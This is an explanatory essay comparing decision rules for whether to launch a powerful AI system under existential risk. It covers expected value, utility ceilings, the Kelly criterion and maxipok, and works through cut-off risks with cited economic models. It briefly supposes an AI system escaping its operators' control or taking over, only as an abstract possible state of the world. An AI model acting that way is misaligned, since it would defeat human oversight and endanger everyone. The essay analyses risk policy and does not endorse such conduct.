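# Decision rules for catastrophic AI risk: maxipok, precaution and expected value

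## The choice, the uncertainty and the tolerable level of risk

A decision rule is a procedure for choosing among options whose outcomes are uncertain, using the possible outcomes and whatever is known about their probabilities. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have proposed many such rules, often with medical treatment or climate policy in mind, and different rules lead to different choices even from the same facts. The same rules apply to deciding whether to launch AI systems that could bring enormous benefits but could also cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

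Suppose two members of a committee must decide whether to launch a very powerful AI system. Both want humanity to survive, have read the same safety tests, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe after launch at 10%. They also agree on how good the world would be if all went well. One votes to launch because a 90% chance of such a world outweighs a 10% chance of losing everything. The other votes against because a 10% chance of losing everything is too high, however good the world might otherwise be. Neither has miscalculated, and further safety tests would not obviously resolve their disagreement.

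Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton come close to being such a pair. Musk, an entrepreneur, told a seminar audience that he probably agreed with Hinton on a chance of about 10% or 20% that AI will end humanity, but added that "the probable positive scenario outweighs the negative scenario", as the Pakistani newspaper The News reported. In April 2025 Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, described himself as "happening to agree with Elon Musk" on 10% to 20% and urged the public to press governments for regulation, according to Nolan (2025) in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. It is less clear whether the two men follow different decision rules. Musk may expect more from success than Hinton does, and a person can want regulation without wanting to stop AI development.

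### Options, states and dominance

Decision theory has terms for distinguishing such cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) describe a decision maker who chooses from a set of options, *C*, without knowing which of a set of possible states of the world, *S*, is the true one. Each state specifies everything the decision maker does not know that affects the outcome, such as whether the system will stay under its operators' control. A welfare function, *w*(*c*, *s*), assigns a number to how good the outcome of option *c* would be in state *s*. If probabilities are available, they apply to the states.

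When a committee does not know the true state, it has to compare options using a row of numbers for each, one per possible state, instead of a single number. Most decision rules reduce each row to one figure. Expected value averages the row, weighting each number by the probability of its state, while maximin uses only the lowest number.

Option *d* dominates option *c* when *w*(*d*, *s*) ≥ *w*(*c*, *s*) in every state and *w*(*d*, *s*) > *w*(*c*, *s*) in at least one. Suppose a company can launch the same system with or without a reliable off switch, and the switch costs nothing and causes no delay. Launching with the switch is equally good if the system behaves as intended and better if it misbehaves, so the company should discard the option of launching without it. Dominitz and Manski find essentially a consensus among researchers that dominated options should be discarded, provided that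 identifying them takes no resources. Swapping a dominated option for the one that dominates it cannot make the outcome worse in any state, so a person can accept the swap without knowing any probabilities, whatever their attitude to risk.

The consensus ends when each remaining option is best in some state. Launching a system is best if it is safe and refraining is best if it is not, so choosing between them requires a rule for weighing a gain in one state against a loss in another. The payoffs alone do not determine that rule. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote in 1967 that situations with a single best rule are "rare and uninteresting". In their view, a way of choosing can at most be reasonable, and decision theory does not rank expected value, maximin or minimax regret (which compares options by how far each could fall short of the best one) as more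 intelligent than the others.

Even dominance depends on which states are on the list. If the list leaves out every state in which the system escapes control, launching dominates refraining, so a person who regards AI takeover as science fiction has no dilemma for a decision rule to solve. Dominitz and Manski explain that too short a list makes some options look dominated when they are not, while too long a list keeps options that credible evidence would eliminate. They have no formula for the right length, and admit that words like "credible" and "realistic" only move the vagueness elsewhere. Much of the public disagreement about AI is about which states belong on the list, and no decision rule can settle that.

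### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

Rules also differ in how much knowledge they require. Expected value needs a probability for every state, while maximin needs none. The choice between them therefore depends partly on what kind of knowledge people have about an AI catastrophe. The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty are radically different. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) works out what this difference means for regulators.

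Under *risk*, people can list the outcomes and give each a probability. If a hospital tests an AI system on 10,000 old scans with known tumours and counts 300 misses, it can estimate the chance of a miss on similar scans at about 3%. Under *bounded uncertainty*, people know that the probability lies within some band but know nothing about where in the band it lies. Hinton's 10% to 20% is an example if he means it as a band and not as a loose way of saying 15%. Under *pure Knightian uncertainty*, which economists also call ambiguity or deep uncertainty, people can list the outcomes but cannot give them any probabilities. Sunstein's example is the chance that AI will produce horrific harm within the next 50 years, which he asks whether to put at 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. There are no past cases to count, and he doubts that anyone has another basis for choosing. This condition is less severe than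 ignorance, in which people cannot even list what might go wrong.

These conditions differ by degree. Sunstein notes that a probability between 1.99% and 2% is practically risk, while one somewhere between 1% and 99% is close to pure uncertainty. In his 2025 interview, according to Nolan, Hinton said that the chance of AI taking control is very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%, and that he thought pretty much all the experts could agree on that. If he is right about the experts, the range they agree on is one that Sunstein considers close to pure uncertainty.

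Published estimates do little to narrow the uncertainty. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects several. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the probability of doom at 99.99%. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has put a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some estimates cover only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Hinton told CNN that all such numbers, including his own, are wild guesses based on gut feeling.

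Many economists deny that Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty is valid. Milton Friedman, following the statistician Leonard Savage, held that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event, since their choices reveal one. On this view, a committee that votes to launch has shown that it takes the risk to be below some level, even if it says it is deeply uncertain. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, yet the dogs may still face real uncertainty. This is a good reply to the claim that uncertainty does not exist, because a number inferred from someone's behaviour is evidence about that person and hardly about AI. It is weaker against the more modest view that people who have to choose anyway might as well write down their guess and be consistent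 about it. Sunstein himself grants that pure Knightian uncertainty is "pretty rare" in regulation, and that regulators more often face some band of probabilities.

Regulators can sometimes make a decision knowing only the range of possible outcomes. Sunstein imagines a new technology, perhaps some use of AI, that will cost society $500 million and bring benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion. Regulators should not ban it, and they don't need probabilities within the range to decide this, because allowing it is better in every case and therefore dominates a ban. The decision becomes difficult when the range includes the point at which the right choice changes.

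### Tolerable risk

The tolerable risk, or cut-off, written *p*\*, is the highest probability of catastrophe, *p*, at which launching is still the right choice under a given rule. The two committee members agree that *p* is 10%, but they disagree about launching because the first has a *p*\* of at least 10% and the second has a lower one.

In *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post from February 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called an informal version of this quantity the "Faust parameter". A person's Faust parameter is "the maximum probability they'd accept of an existential catastrophe" in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, insofar as those questions have answers. Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

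A reader objected that this was inconsistent with wanting AI to go ahead, because nobody could reasonably put the probability of doom below about 0.3. Whether or not the objection was right, the reader distinguished the tolerable level of risk (0.02) from the estimated level (0.3). Other readers confused the two, and Aaronson had to point out in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that he had never given 2% as his estimate of the danger. He then added to the confusion by giving an estimate of about 2% for the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central causal role in human extinction. He gave a similar or higher chance to its playing a central role in saving humanity, and favoured proceeding with extreme caution.

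The Faust parameter differs from *p*\* in three ways that matter for comparing rules. It counts only knowledge as a benefit, not the longer lives or greater wealth that AI might bring. Its definition doesn't specify how dangerous the world would be without the bargain, although even before AI, Aaronson put the chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century far above 2%, from nuclear war, climate change and other causes. He also arrived at his value for the parameter by introspection, so others can't check it the way they can recompute a cut-off from a stated rule and stated values.

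### The shared example

To compare the rules fairly, each one needs the same problem to work on. Suppose that someone who acts for all of humanity must choose, once, between launching an advanced AI system and refraining. An existential catastrophe is worth 0. The status quo, a world that carries on much as it is, is worth 1, and success with AI is worth 10. (The status quo and success both count as "OK" outcomes in the language of maxipok, since neither involves an existential catastrophe.)

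Launching leads to catastrophe with probability *p* and to success with probability 1 − *p*. Refraining carries a background risk, *b*, of 2%, which is the chance that a pandemic, a nuclear war or something else causes an existential catastrophe even if nobody launches the system. A successful launch ends the background risk, for example because the system helps to prevent pandemics and wars. There are four possible states.

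| State of the world | Value of launching | Value of refraining |
|---|---|---|
| AI is safe; no other catastrophe is coming | 10 | 1 |
| AI is safe; another catastrophe is coming | 10 | 0 |
| AI is unsafe; no other catastrophe is coming | 0 | 1 |
| AI is unsafe; another catastrophe is coming | 0 | 0 |

The two states with unsafe AI have a combined probability of *p*, and the two with another catastrophe on its way have a combined probability of 2%. Neither option dominates when *p* is strictly between 0 and 1, because launching is better in both states where AI is safe, and refraining is better where AI is unsafe and no other catastrophe is coming. Launching dominates if *p* is 0, since the unsafe states are then ruled out, and refraining dominates if *p* is 1, since the safe states are. Everyone who accepts dominance agrees about those two cases, so the decision rules can differ only for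 values of *p* in between.

The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured how much better success would be than the status quo, and a person could defend 2 or a million instead of 10. The 2% is not a forecast and is unrelated to Aaronson's figure. The example also gives every existential catastrophe a value of 0, although some people would rate a future of permanent misery as worse than an empty one. It leaves out the option to wait and the possibility that a rival might launch first.

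### Probabilities, values and rules

People who disagree about launching may disagree about probabilities, values or decision rules. Yampolskiy and LeCun disagree about probabilities, and would probably still disagree about policy if they used the same rule. Two people who agree on the odds may differ in values, for instance over how much it matters that future generations exist, or whether a world with successful AI would be ten times as good as this one or only slightly better. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, similarly separates values, which determine what counts as social welfare, from the state of science, which determines what anyone knows about a policy's consequences. The committee members at the start agreed on both the odds and the value of the outcomes, but voted differently because they used different rules.

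In the shared example, everyone uses the same probabilities and the same fixed values of 0, 1 and 10. The probability *p* can vary, but it is always the same for everyone, so any difference between two cut-offs must come from the rules.

Real disputes are seldom as clear as the example. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed at the company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

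Coxon's own explanation suggests that he differs from those who stay at Anthropic over consequences, rather than over which decision rule to apply to the same probability. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. He added that what he called excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes helps to justify pushing ahead. Someone who stays may believe that if one careful company stops, less careful ones take its place and the danger hardly falls. A person can reject that belief without rejecting anyone's decision rule. Working at Anthropic also does not imply support for launching at full speed, since Amodei has himself called for a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. The options are different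 too, because a single company can only decide whether to take part in a race that others will continue, whereas in the shared example refraining means that nobody launches.

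## Expected value: how benefits buy risk

The committee member who voted to launch despite a 10% chance of catastrophe was using expected value, which picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average value. In the shared example, that average is 10(1 − *p*) for launching and, because of the 2% background risk, 0.98 for refraining. Launching is at least as good as refraining when 10(1 − *p*) ≥ 0.98, or *p* ≤ 0.902, so the rule allows a risk of catastrophe of about 90%.

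The same steps work for other numbers. Let *G* be the value of success divided by the value of the status quo, with catastrophe at 0. Launching then has an expected value of *G*(1 − *p*) and refraining has one of 1 − *b*. The two are equal at

*p*\* = 1 − (1 − *b*)/*G*

The cut-off rises with *G*, because a larger benefit makes up for a smaller chance of getting it. If *G* is 1, the only benefit of success is removing the background risk, so the cut-off equals that risk, 2%. It is 51% if *G* is 2 and 99% if *G* is 100. If *G* is a million, someone following the rule would launch with about one chance in a million of survival. The background risk matters much less. When *G* is 10, raising that risk from 2% to 20% moves the cut-off only from 90% to 92%.

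One can also run the formula backwards to infer from a person's vote how much they must value success. If the committee member who voted against a 10% risk was using expected value, that member must have thought success would be less than 9% better than the status quo. If Musk follows this rule and puts the risk at 20%, he only has to think success would be about 23% better to accept it. Under expected value, even someone with very little enthusiasm for AI would accept risks of this size, so many people who reject them are probably not using it.

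They might also rate catastrophe below 0. If it meant permanent misery, worth −10, success would be 20 units above catastrophe and the status quo 11 units above it. *G*, measured from catastrophe, would then fall from 10 to 20/11, and the cut-off from 90% to 46%.

An insurer with a million policies has a practical reason to use expected value, because it can count on its average payout being close to the expected one. Humanity launches only once. At a 10% risk it gets either 10 or 0 and cannot get the average of 9, so people who defend expected value for single choices argue instead that anyone who departs from it will end up with contradictory preferences.

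### Life expectancy for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) replaces the arbitrary 10 with years of life, which can be counted. He takes a person-affecting standpoint, meaning that he considers only the interests of people alive today and gives no weight to future generations whose existence depends on the choice.

Bostrom puts the average remaining life of people now alive at 40 years, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. If superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) led to medicine that stopped ageing, people might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. Suppose that humanity must launch superintelligence immediately or never, and that launching kills everyone at once with probability *x*.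 Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* must be below about 97%. This is the same formula with *G* = 35 and no separate background risk.

He compares the choice to risky surgery for a heart condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, so people who refrain are also at risk.

The 97% depends heavily on how much life success would add and on whether distant years count in full. If people gained only 20 years, for an average of 60 instead of 40, the cut-off would be 33%. Discounting has a similar effect. At 3% a year, the rate that Bostrom treats as medium, 1,400 years of life expectancy count for about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years count for about 18. The cut-off for launching now rather than never then drops to 44%. (Bostrom goes on to model when to launch and what to learn from safety tests, which turns the single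 choice into a choice of dates.)

In Bostrom's simple model, launching would lengthen lives on average at any risk up to 97%. This does not mean that a 97% risk is acceptable, because the model ignores future generations, diminishing returns and the different positions of the old and the young. He writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

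In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström finds this disclaimer inadequate and accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The accusation has some basis, since Bostrom's abstract describes high probabilities of catastrophe as "often worth accepting", although the sentence before it states the person-affecting standpoint. But the accusation is about how Bostrom presents his argument and does not affect the calculation.

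Two of Häggström's other objections are stronger. He expects that average people, asked what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question crazy rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He cites no survey, but if he is right, life-years are a poor measure of what people care about, and Bostrom's *G* is too high even for people now alive. Häggström also thinks that nobody should launch without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Adjusting *G* cannot answer this objection, because it concerns who may take the gamble, however good the gamble is.

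Another difficulty comes from a footnote in which Bostrom allows that the probability of doom could stand, more generally, for the expected fraction of the population that dies at launch. The model then gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 years for each survivor. Most people would find it monstrous to kill 97% of humanity for the benefit of the rest. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations has a reason to think the gamble is worse, since the survivors of a 97% loss could at least rebuild. A defender of the model can answer that killing some people for the sake of others differs morally from running a risk that everyone shares. That may be so, but a sum of life-years leaves out that difference.

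The 97% cut-off depends on ignoring future generations. Suppose that humanity's survival is worth an extra *F* life-years for each person now alive, and that this value is the same with or without AI. The cut-off becomes 1 − (40 + *F*)/(1,400 + *F*), which is 49% if *F* is 1,400 and 12% if *F* is 10,000. It would fall less if AI also improved the lives of future generations. The decision rule is still expected value, and the cut-off falls only because the calculation includes more lives.

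### Diminishing returns

Expected value calculations can account for twice as much of a good thing being less than twice as good. A second million dollars usually improves a life less than the first, and Bostrom thinks that many people feel the same about years. Ten extra years may matter more to them if they would otherwise have 30 than if they would otherwise have 1,390. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, although flipping would not change their expected number of years.

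Economists represent diminishing returns with a utility function, a curve that converts an amount of something into a value. Bostrom's raises life-years to a power. Estimates from health economics typically put the exponent between 0.65 and 0.85, and he uses 0.74 as his middle case. In the shared example, raising 10 to the power 0.74 gives about 5.5, so the cut-off falls from 90% to about 82%. For 40 years against 1,400, without discounting, it falls from 97% to 93%.

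These are still enormous risks. A power function flattens but never stops rising, so *G* can grow without limit as the quantity of the good increases. The cut-off falls much further if value has a ceiling, which economists call bounded utility. If success can be worth at most 1.2 times the status quo, however rich and long-lived people become, the cut-off cannot exceed 1 − 0.98/1.2, or about 18%. Much of the disagreement among people who use expected value is therefore about whether the ceiling exists and how high it is.

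### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, shows how much a ceiling matters when the benefit of AI is economic growth. In his model, AI raises consumption per person at a rate *g* for each year that it runs, but also brings a yearly probability *δ* of human extinction. A social planner, an imaginary decision maker who acts for everyone, chooses how many years, *T*, to run it. For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and survivors enjoy the resulting consumption for ever. Consumption ends up at *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*), and humanity survives with probability e^(−*δT*). The planner picks the *T* that maximizes the probability of survival multiplied by the utility of consumption, *u*(*c*).

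An extra year of AI makes people richer by *g*, but with probability *δ* it destroys everything they have, including what earlier years of AI gave them. The planner should stop when the gain and the expected loss are equal, at the level of consumption *c*\* for which

*v*(*c*\*) = *g*/*δ*, where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*)/(*u*′(*c*)*c*)

Here *u*′(*c*) is the utility of a little more consumption, and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the United States, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000 per person, so *v* is about 6 today. If AI brings growth of 10% a year and an extinction risk of 1% a year, *g*/*δ* is 10. The planner should run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption.

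How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which Jones measures with a parameter, *γ*. At *γ* = 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, and utility has no upper limit. Consumption must then grow 55-fold to raise the value of a year of life from 6 to 10. At 10% annual growth that takes 40 years, and a 1% annual risk over those years adds up to a 33% chance of extinction.

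Utility has a ceiling for any *γ* above 1. At *γ* = 2, a year of life is worth ten years of consumption once consumption has risen by 57%. The planner stops running the AI after four and a half years, accepting a total risk of 4%. At *γ* = 3, the AI runs for less than two and a half years and the total risk is 2%.

Jones then doubles the annual risk to 2%. The ratio *g*/*δ* falls to 5, which is below today's 6, so the planner should stop at once, even with logarithmic utility. Jones admits he made up both risk figures. Nobody can currently tell such risks apart, yet with logarithmic utility, going from 1% to 2% cuts the time the planner should run AI from forty years to zero.

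The model also implies that poorer people should accept more risk, because extra consumption benefits them more. At *γ* = 2, a society with half of average American consumption would reach the same stopping point after about 11 years, at a total risk of about 11%.

The utility curve that produces the cautious results implies that life on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than death, which is hard to believe about the billions of people who live on less. To match a value of 6 today at *γ* = 2, utility has to be 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of the present American average, and this is negative when *c* is below one seventh. The cut-offs for a country as rich as the United States depend only on the curve above today's American level, so they could still hold if the curve were corrected at low consumption. But this implausible result is a reason not to treat the curve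 as a measurement of how good human lives are.

### One-time risk and longer lives

Jones's second model is closer to the shared example. AI poses a one-time extinction risk at launch, and the planner compares total welfare with and without it. The cut-off risk is 1 minus the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with successful AI, which is the expected-value formula with no background risk. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, Jones considers growth of 10% a year and a "singularity" in which consumption becomes infinite immediately. In some cases, AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

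| One-time risk that Jones's planner accepts | *γ* = 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption, half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When *γ* is 1 or lower, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, a result that Jones finds unappealing. At *γ* = 2, infinite consumption is hardly better than 10% growth. It raises yearly utility only from 6 to the ceiling of 7. If the alternative were to stay at today's level for ever, that gain would justify a risk of one in seven (14%). But ordinary growth of 2% a year also moves people towards the ceiling, though more slowly, which halves the acceptable risk to 7%.

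Longer lives raise the cut-off because the ceiling limits how good a year can be, not how many years people have. Jones describes lower mortality and existential risk as "in the same units". With *γ* = 3 and 10% growth, halving the death rate raises the cut-off from 1.9% to 26.5%. This explains most of the apparent conflict between Jones's low cut-offs and Bostrom's 97%. Bostrom's benefit is extra years, with only mildly diminishing returns, whereas most of Jones's cautious results concern extra consumption. Jones's smaller numbers are therefore more relevant to someone who expects AI to make people rich but not to cure ageing.

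Jones finds that caring more about the distant future lowers the cut-off only if AI leaves mortality unchanged. With infinite consumption and *γ* = 2, a lower discount rate then reduces the cut-off from 7% to 3%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in the discount rate raises the cut-off from 30% to 91%, because all future generations would live longer too. The 91% partly reflects an assumption that the birth rate stays fixed, so that fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. Jones also considers a world in which a constant number of people are born each year and the future is not discounted. In that world, doubling the length of life justifies a risk of up to 50%.

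All these results treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same risk. Jones acknowledges that many people see extinction as worse, and that their cut-offs could be lower. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a paper on how extinction risk affects people's patience, gives a reason for the distinction. It explains that people who are not purely selfish can partly insure against their own deaths by having children, who carry on after them, but nobody can insure against extinction this way. The "same units" argument therefore holds for people who care only about their own survival, and weakens as people care more about what outlives them.

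Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find that the answer depends critically on whether utility has a ceiling. They ask how much existential risk a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster growth after an AI takeover, using values of Jones's parameter from 0.7 to 2. They prefer values above 1, which put a ceiling on utility and are supported by most of the estimates they cite. With such values, the planner may forgo transformative AI altogether if the extinction risk cannot be reduced to zero. The gains from abundance can outweigh the loss of the future only if utility is unbounded, and even then the planner would pay a great deal to make AI safer.

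Expected value can thus support large spending on safety even where it supports launching. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that American policy analysts typically value a life at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, this comes to about 5% of GDP a year. How much a government should spend depends on how effectively the money reduces the risk, which nobody knows. Jones therefore ran ten million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk and the effectiveness of spending. The best level of spending averaged about 8% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was too small or spending did too little to reduce it. In the published version, Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP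 a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considered, even if future generations are given no weight.

### Why a Kelly bettor refuses

Gamblers have used logarithms to reach a much more cautious conclusion than Jones's planner. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) shows how a gambler with some advance information about the results can make money grow at the fastest possible exponential rate. *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion* (Thorp, 1975) defines the method, now known as the Kelly criterion, as choosing the bets that maximize the expected logarithm of wealth.

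The blogger Scott Alexander applies the idea to AI in *Kelly Bets On Civilization*. He imagines a player who can bet any amount, double or nothing, on coin flips and guesses right 75% of the time. Staking everything on each flip maximizes expected wealth, but the player has a 76% chance of having nothing left after five flips. Under the Kelly criterion, the player stakes half of their current money each time. Alexander considers science and technology great bets, but thinks that nobody should stake everything on even a great bet, and that "pursuing a technology that could destroy the world is betting 100%." He does not treat this as an absolute ban, because even the first vaccination carried some minute risk of disaster, and he finds the prospect of never trying to build AI depressing.

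A strict Kelly bettor would allow no such exceptions. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so any chance of losing everything gives a bet an expected logarithm of minus infinity, whatever the prize. Jones's planner also uses a logarithm, yet accepts a 33% chance of extinction.

Jones and the Kelly bettor differ in how they score ruin. Jones sets the utility of death at 0 and the utility of life at 6 + log *c*, where *c* is consumption relative to today's. Extinction today is therefore a large but finite loss of 6 units, as bad as having everyone live for ever on about $100 a year. After forty years of AI, survivors have a utility of 10, so a 67% chance of surviving is worth 6.7, more than the 6 from certain survival at today's consumption. The Kelly bettor uses the logarithm of wealth as utility, which makes ruin infinitely worse than any other outcome.

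The Kelly criterion cannot rank the options in the shared example. Refraining also carries a 2% chance of ruin, so both options have an expected logarithm of minus infinity. One way to repair the rule is to give catastrophe a tiny positive value instead of 0. The cut-off is 16% if catastrophe is worth a millionth of the status quo, and it falls towards 2% as that value approaches 0. In the limit, the bettor picks whichever option has the smaller chance of ruin, regardless of the size of the prize.

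It is also doubtful that the reasons for using the Kelly criterion apply to a single launch. Gamblers who follow it will almost certainly end up richer than those who use a different strategy, but only if they keep playing and reinvesting for long enough. Alexander points out that if humanity tried ten technologies as dangerous as AI, each with even odds, it would have one chance in 1,024 of surviving them all. An expected-value calculation can include this risk and may still favour going ahead. If each success multiplied the value of the world by 10, the expected value of the series would be almost ten million times the status quo, nearly all of it from the one case in 1,024 where humanity survives. Repetition makes the danger of ruin easier to see, but the criterion rules out such gambles because it uses logarithmic utility. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, a forum post, also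 rejects the argument that repeated betting justifies the criterion.

### Does the curve belong to the values or to the rule?

Jones's planner and the Kelly bettor both average a curved function of consumption or wealth. We can therefore describe them either as using expected value with particular values or as using a more cautious rule. The description we choose affects how much of the disagreement about AI we attribute to decision rules.

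One answer is that the curve describes how good each level of consumption is. A world with 55 times today's consumption is less than 55 times as good, and people can see this without thinking about gambles. For example, they can ask whether a given sum would do more good for a poor family than for a rich one. On this view, Jones's planners at *γ* = 1 and *γ* = 2 follow the same rule but disagree about how much extra consumption is worth.

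Alternatively, the curve may represent a reluctance to gamble. Someone might believe that 1,400 years of life are 35 times as good as 40 and still refuse to risk the 40 years they can count on. Bostrom allows this reading when he writes that diminishing returns "can also be viewed as a form of risk-aversion". On this reading, the curve is part of the decision rule, like an extra weight placed directly on bad outcomes.

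Watching people gamble cannot settle the question, because both answers predict the same bets. Comparisons that involve no risk can help, but economists often use a single number to describe both diminishing returns and attitudes to risk. Growiec and Prettner warn that their parameter describes how individuals spread consumption over time and need not describe humanity's willingness to risk extinction, which they call uncharted territory. If the two attitudes differ, we can't use their cut-offs or Jones's to determine how people who accept diminishing returns should judge a gamble with everyone's life.

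In the shared example, success is by stipulation ten times as good as the status quo, so the 10 already includes any diminishing returns and the cut-off under expected value is 90%. If the 10 instead measured wealth or years of life, the exponent of 0.74 would convert it into a value, *G* would be 5.5, and the correct cut-off would be 82%. A person who accepts the stipulation and still applies the exponent to get 82% is using a different rule from expected value.

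The distinction also matters for who should decide. Growiec and Prettner think a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably make the decision, and suspect that these people are exceptionally willing to take existential risks. In his slides on safety spending, Jones similarly wonders whether entrepreneurs are not very risk-averse. If the curve describes how good great wealth would be, such people may be mistaken, and others can argue with them. But if it describes an attitude to risk, they would be imposing their own attitude on everyone else, even though they may have made no mistake.

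## Maxipok: maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe

The committee member who voted against a 10% risk may have been following maxipok, which is short for "maximize the probability of an OK outcome". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an OK outcome as any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. A person who follows the rule picks the option most likely to avoid one, regardless of how good success would be.

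### From the size of the future to a rule

Bostrom estimates how many future lives an existential catastrophe would prevent. He supposes that Earth stays habitable for at least another billion years and that at least a billion people can live on it sustainably. That gives 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, therefore saves 10⁸ lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as a project that is certain to save a million.

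This is his most conservative estimate. If people settled space, the part of the universe within their reach could support at least 10³⁴ years of biological life, or 10⁵⁴ years if most minds ran on computers. Bostrom gives the last figure a mere 1% chance of being correct. He still finds that cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (His premises actually give a multiple of about 10²¹, so he understates his own case.)

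Nearly all of this value lies in the future. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the first war's survivors could still have most of human history ahead of them. If that history contains 10¹⁶ lives, killing the last 1% means losing over a million times as many lives as killing the first 99%.

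The derivation is an expected-value calculation that relies on several assumptions about value. Bostrom assumes that lives usually have positive value and that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also assumes that a life counts the same whenever it occurs, and whether or not the person already exists. Someone who cares only about people now alive rejects that last assumption and so leaves almost all of the 10¹⁶ lives out of the calculation. Bostrom took that standpoint in his 2026 paper on superintelligence, which is the main reason its simple model allowed a risk of up to 97%.

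Bostrom says maxipok is at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion". He does not consider it absolutely valid, because people have moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. He intends it for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole, mainly to help them set priorities. He argues that altruism is scarce, so altruists should not devote their efforts to projects that feel good but achieve far less than reducing existential risk would.

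The arithmetic behind maxipok is powerful when a small reduction in existential risk is weighed against a limited benefit, as when a donor chooses between tracking asteroids and treating malaria. A committee deciding whether to launch advanced AI has to weigh a change in risk against a benefit that may itself be astronomical. The 10¹⁶ lives then count on both sides of the comparison, so the size of the future alone is not a reason to ignore the benefit.

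### A cut-off equal to the background risk

In the shared example, launching leads to an OK outcome with probability 1 − *p*, and refraining does so with probability 1 − *b*. Launching has the better chance when *p* is below *b*, and the options tie when the two are equal. The cut-off is therefore

*p*\* = *b*

or 2%. The value of success, *G*, has dropped out. Someone who follows maxipok would refuse a 3% risk whether success were worth 10, a million or 10⁵⁴.

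The cut-off is above zero only because a successful launch ends the background risk. If success removed only half of that risk, leaving 1%, launching would give a (1 − *p*) × 0.99 chance of an OK outcome, and the cut-off would fall to about 1%. If success removed none of it, the cut-off would be zero. Under maxipok, only a reduction in other existential risks can justify an existential risk from AI.

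The maxipok cut-off therefore depends heavily on the estimate of background risk. Raising *b* from 2% to 20% barely moved the cut-off under expected value, but it moves the maxipok cut-off from 2% to 20%. Under maxipok, people who are pessimistic about pandemics and nuclear war should be more willing to launch, as long as they expect AI to remove those dangers. Aaronson was pessimistic about such dangers, so if he expected AI to remove them, he could accept more risk under maxipok than his Faust parameter of 0.02 allows.

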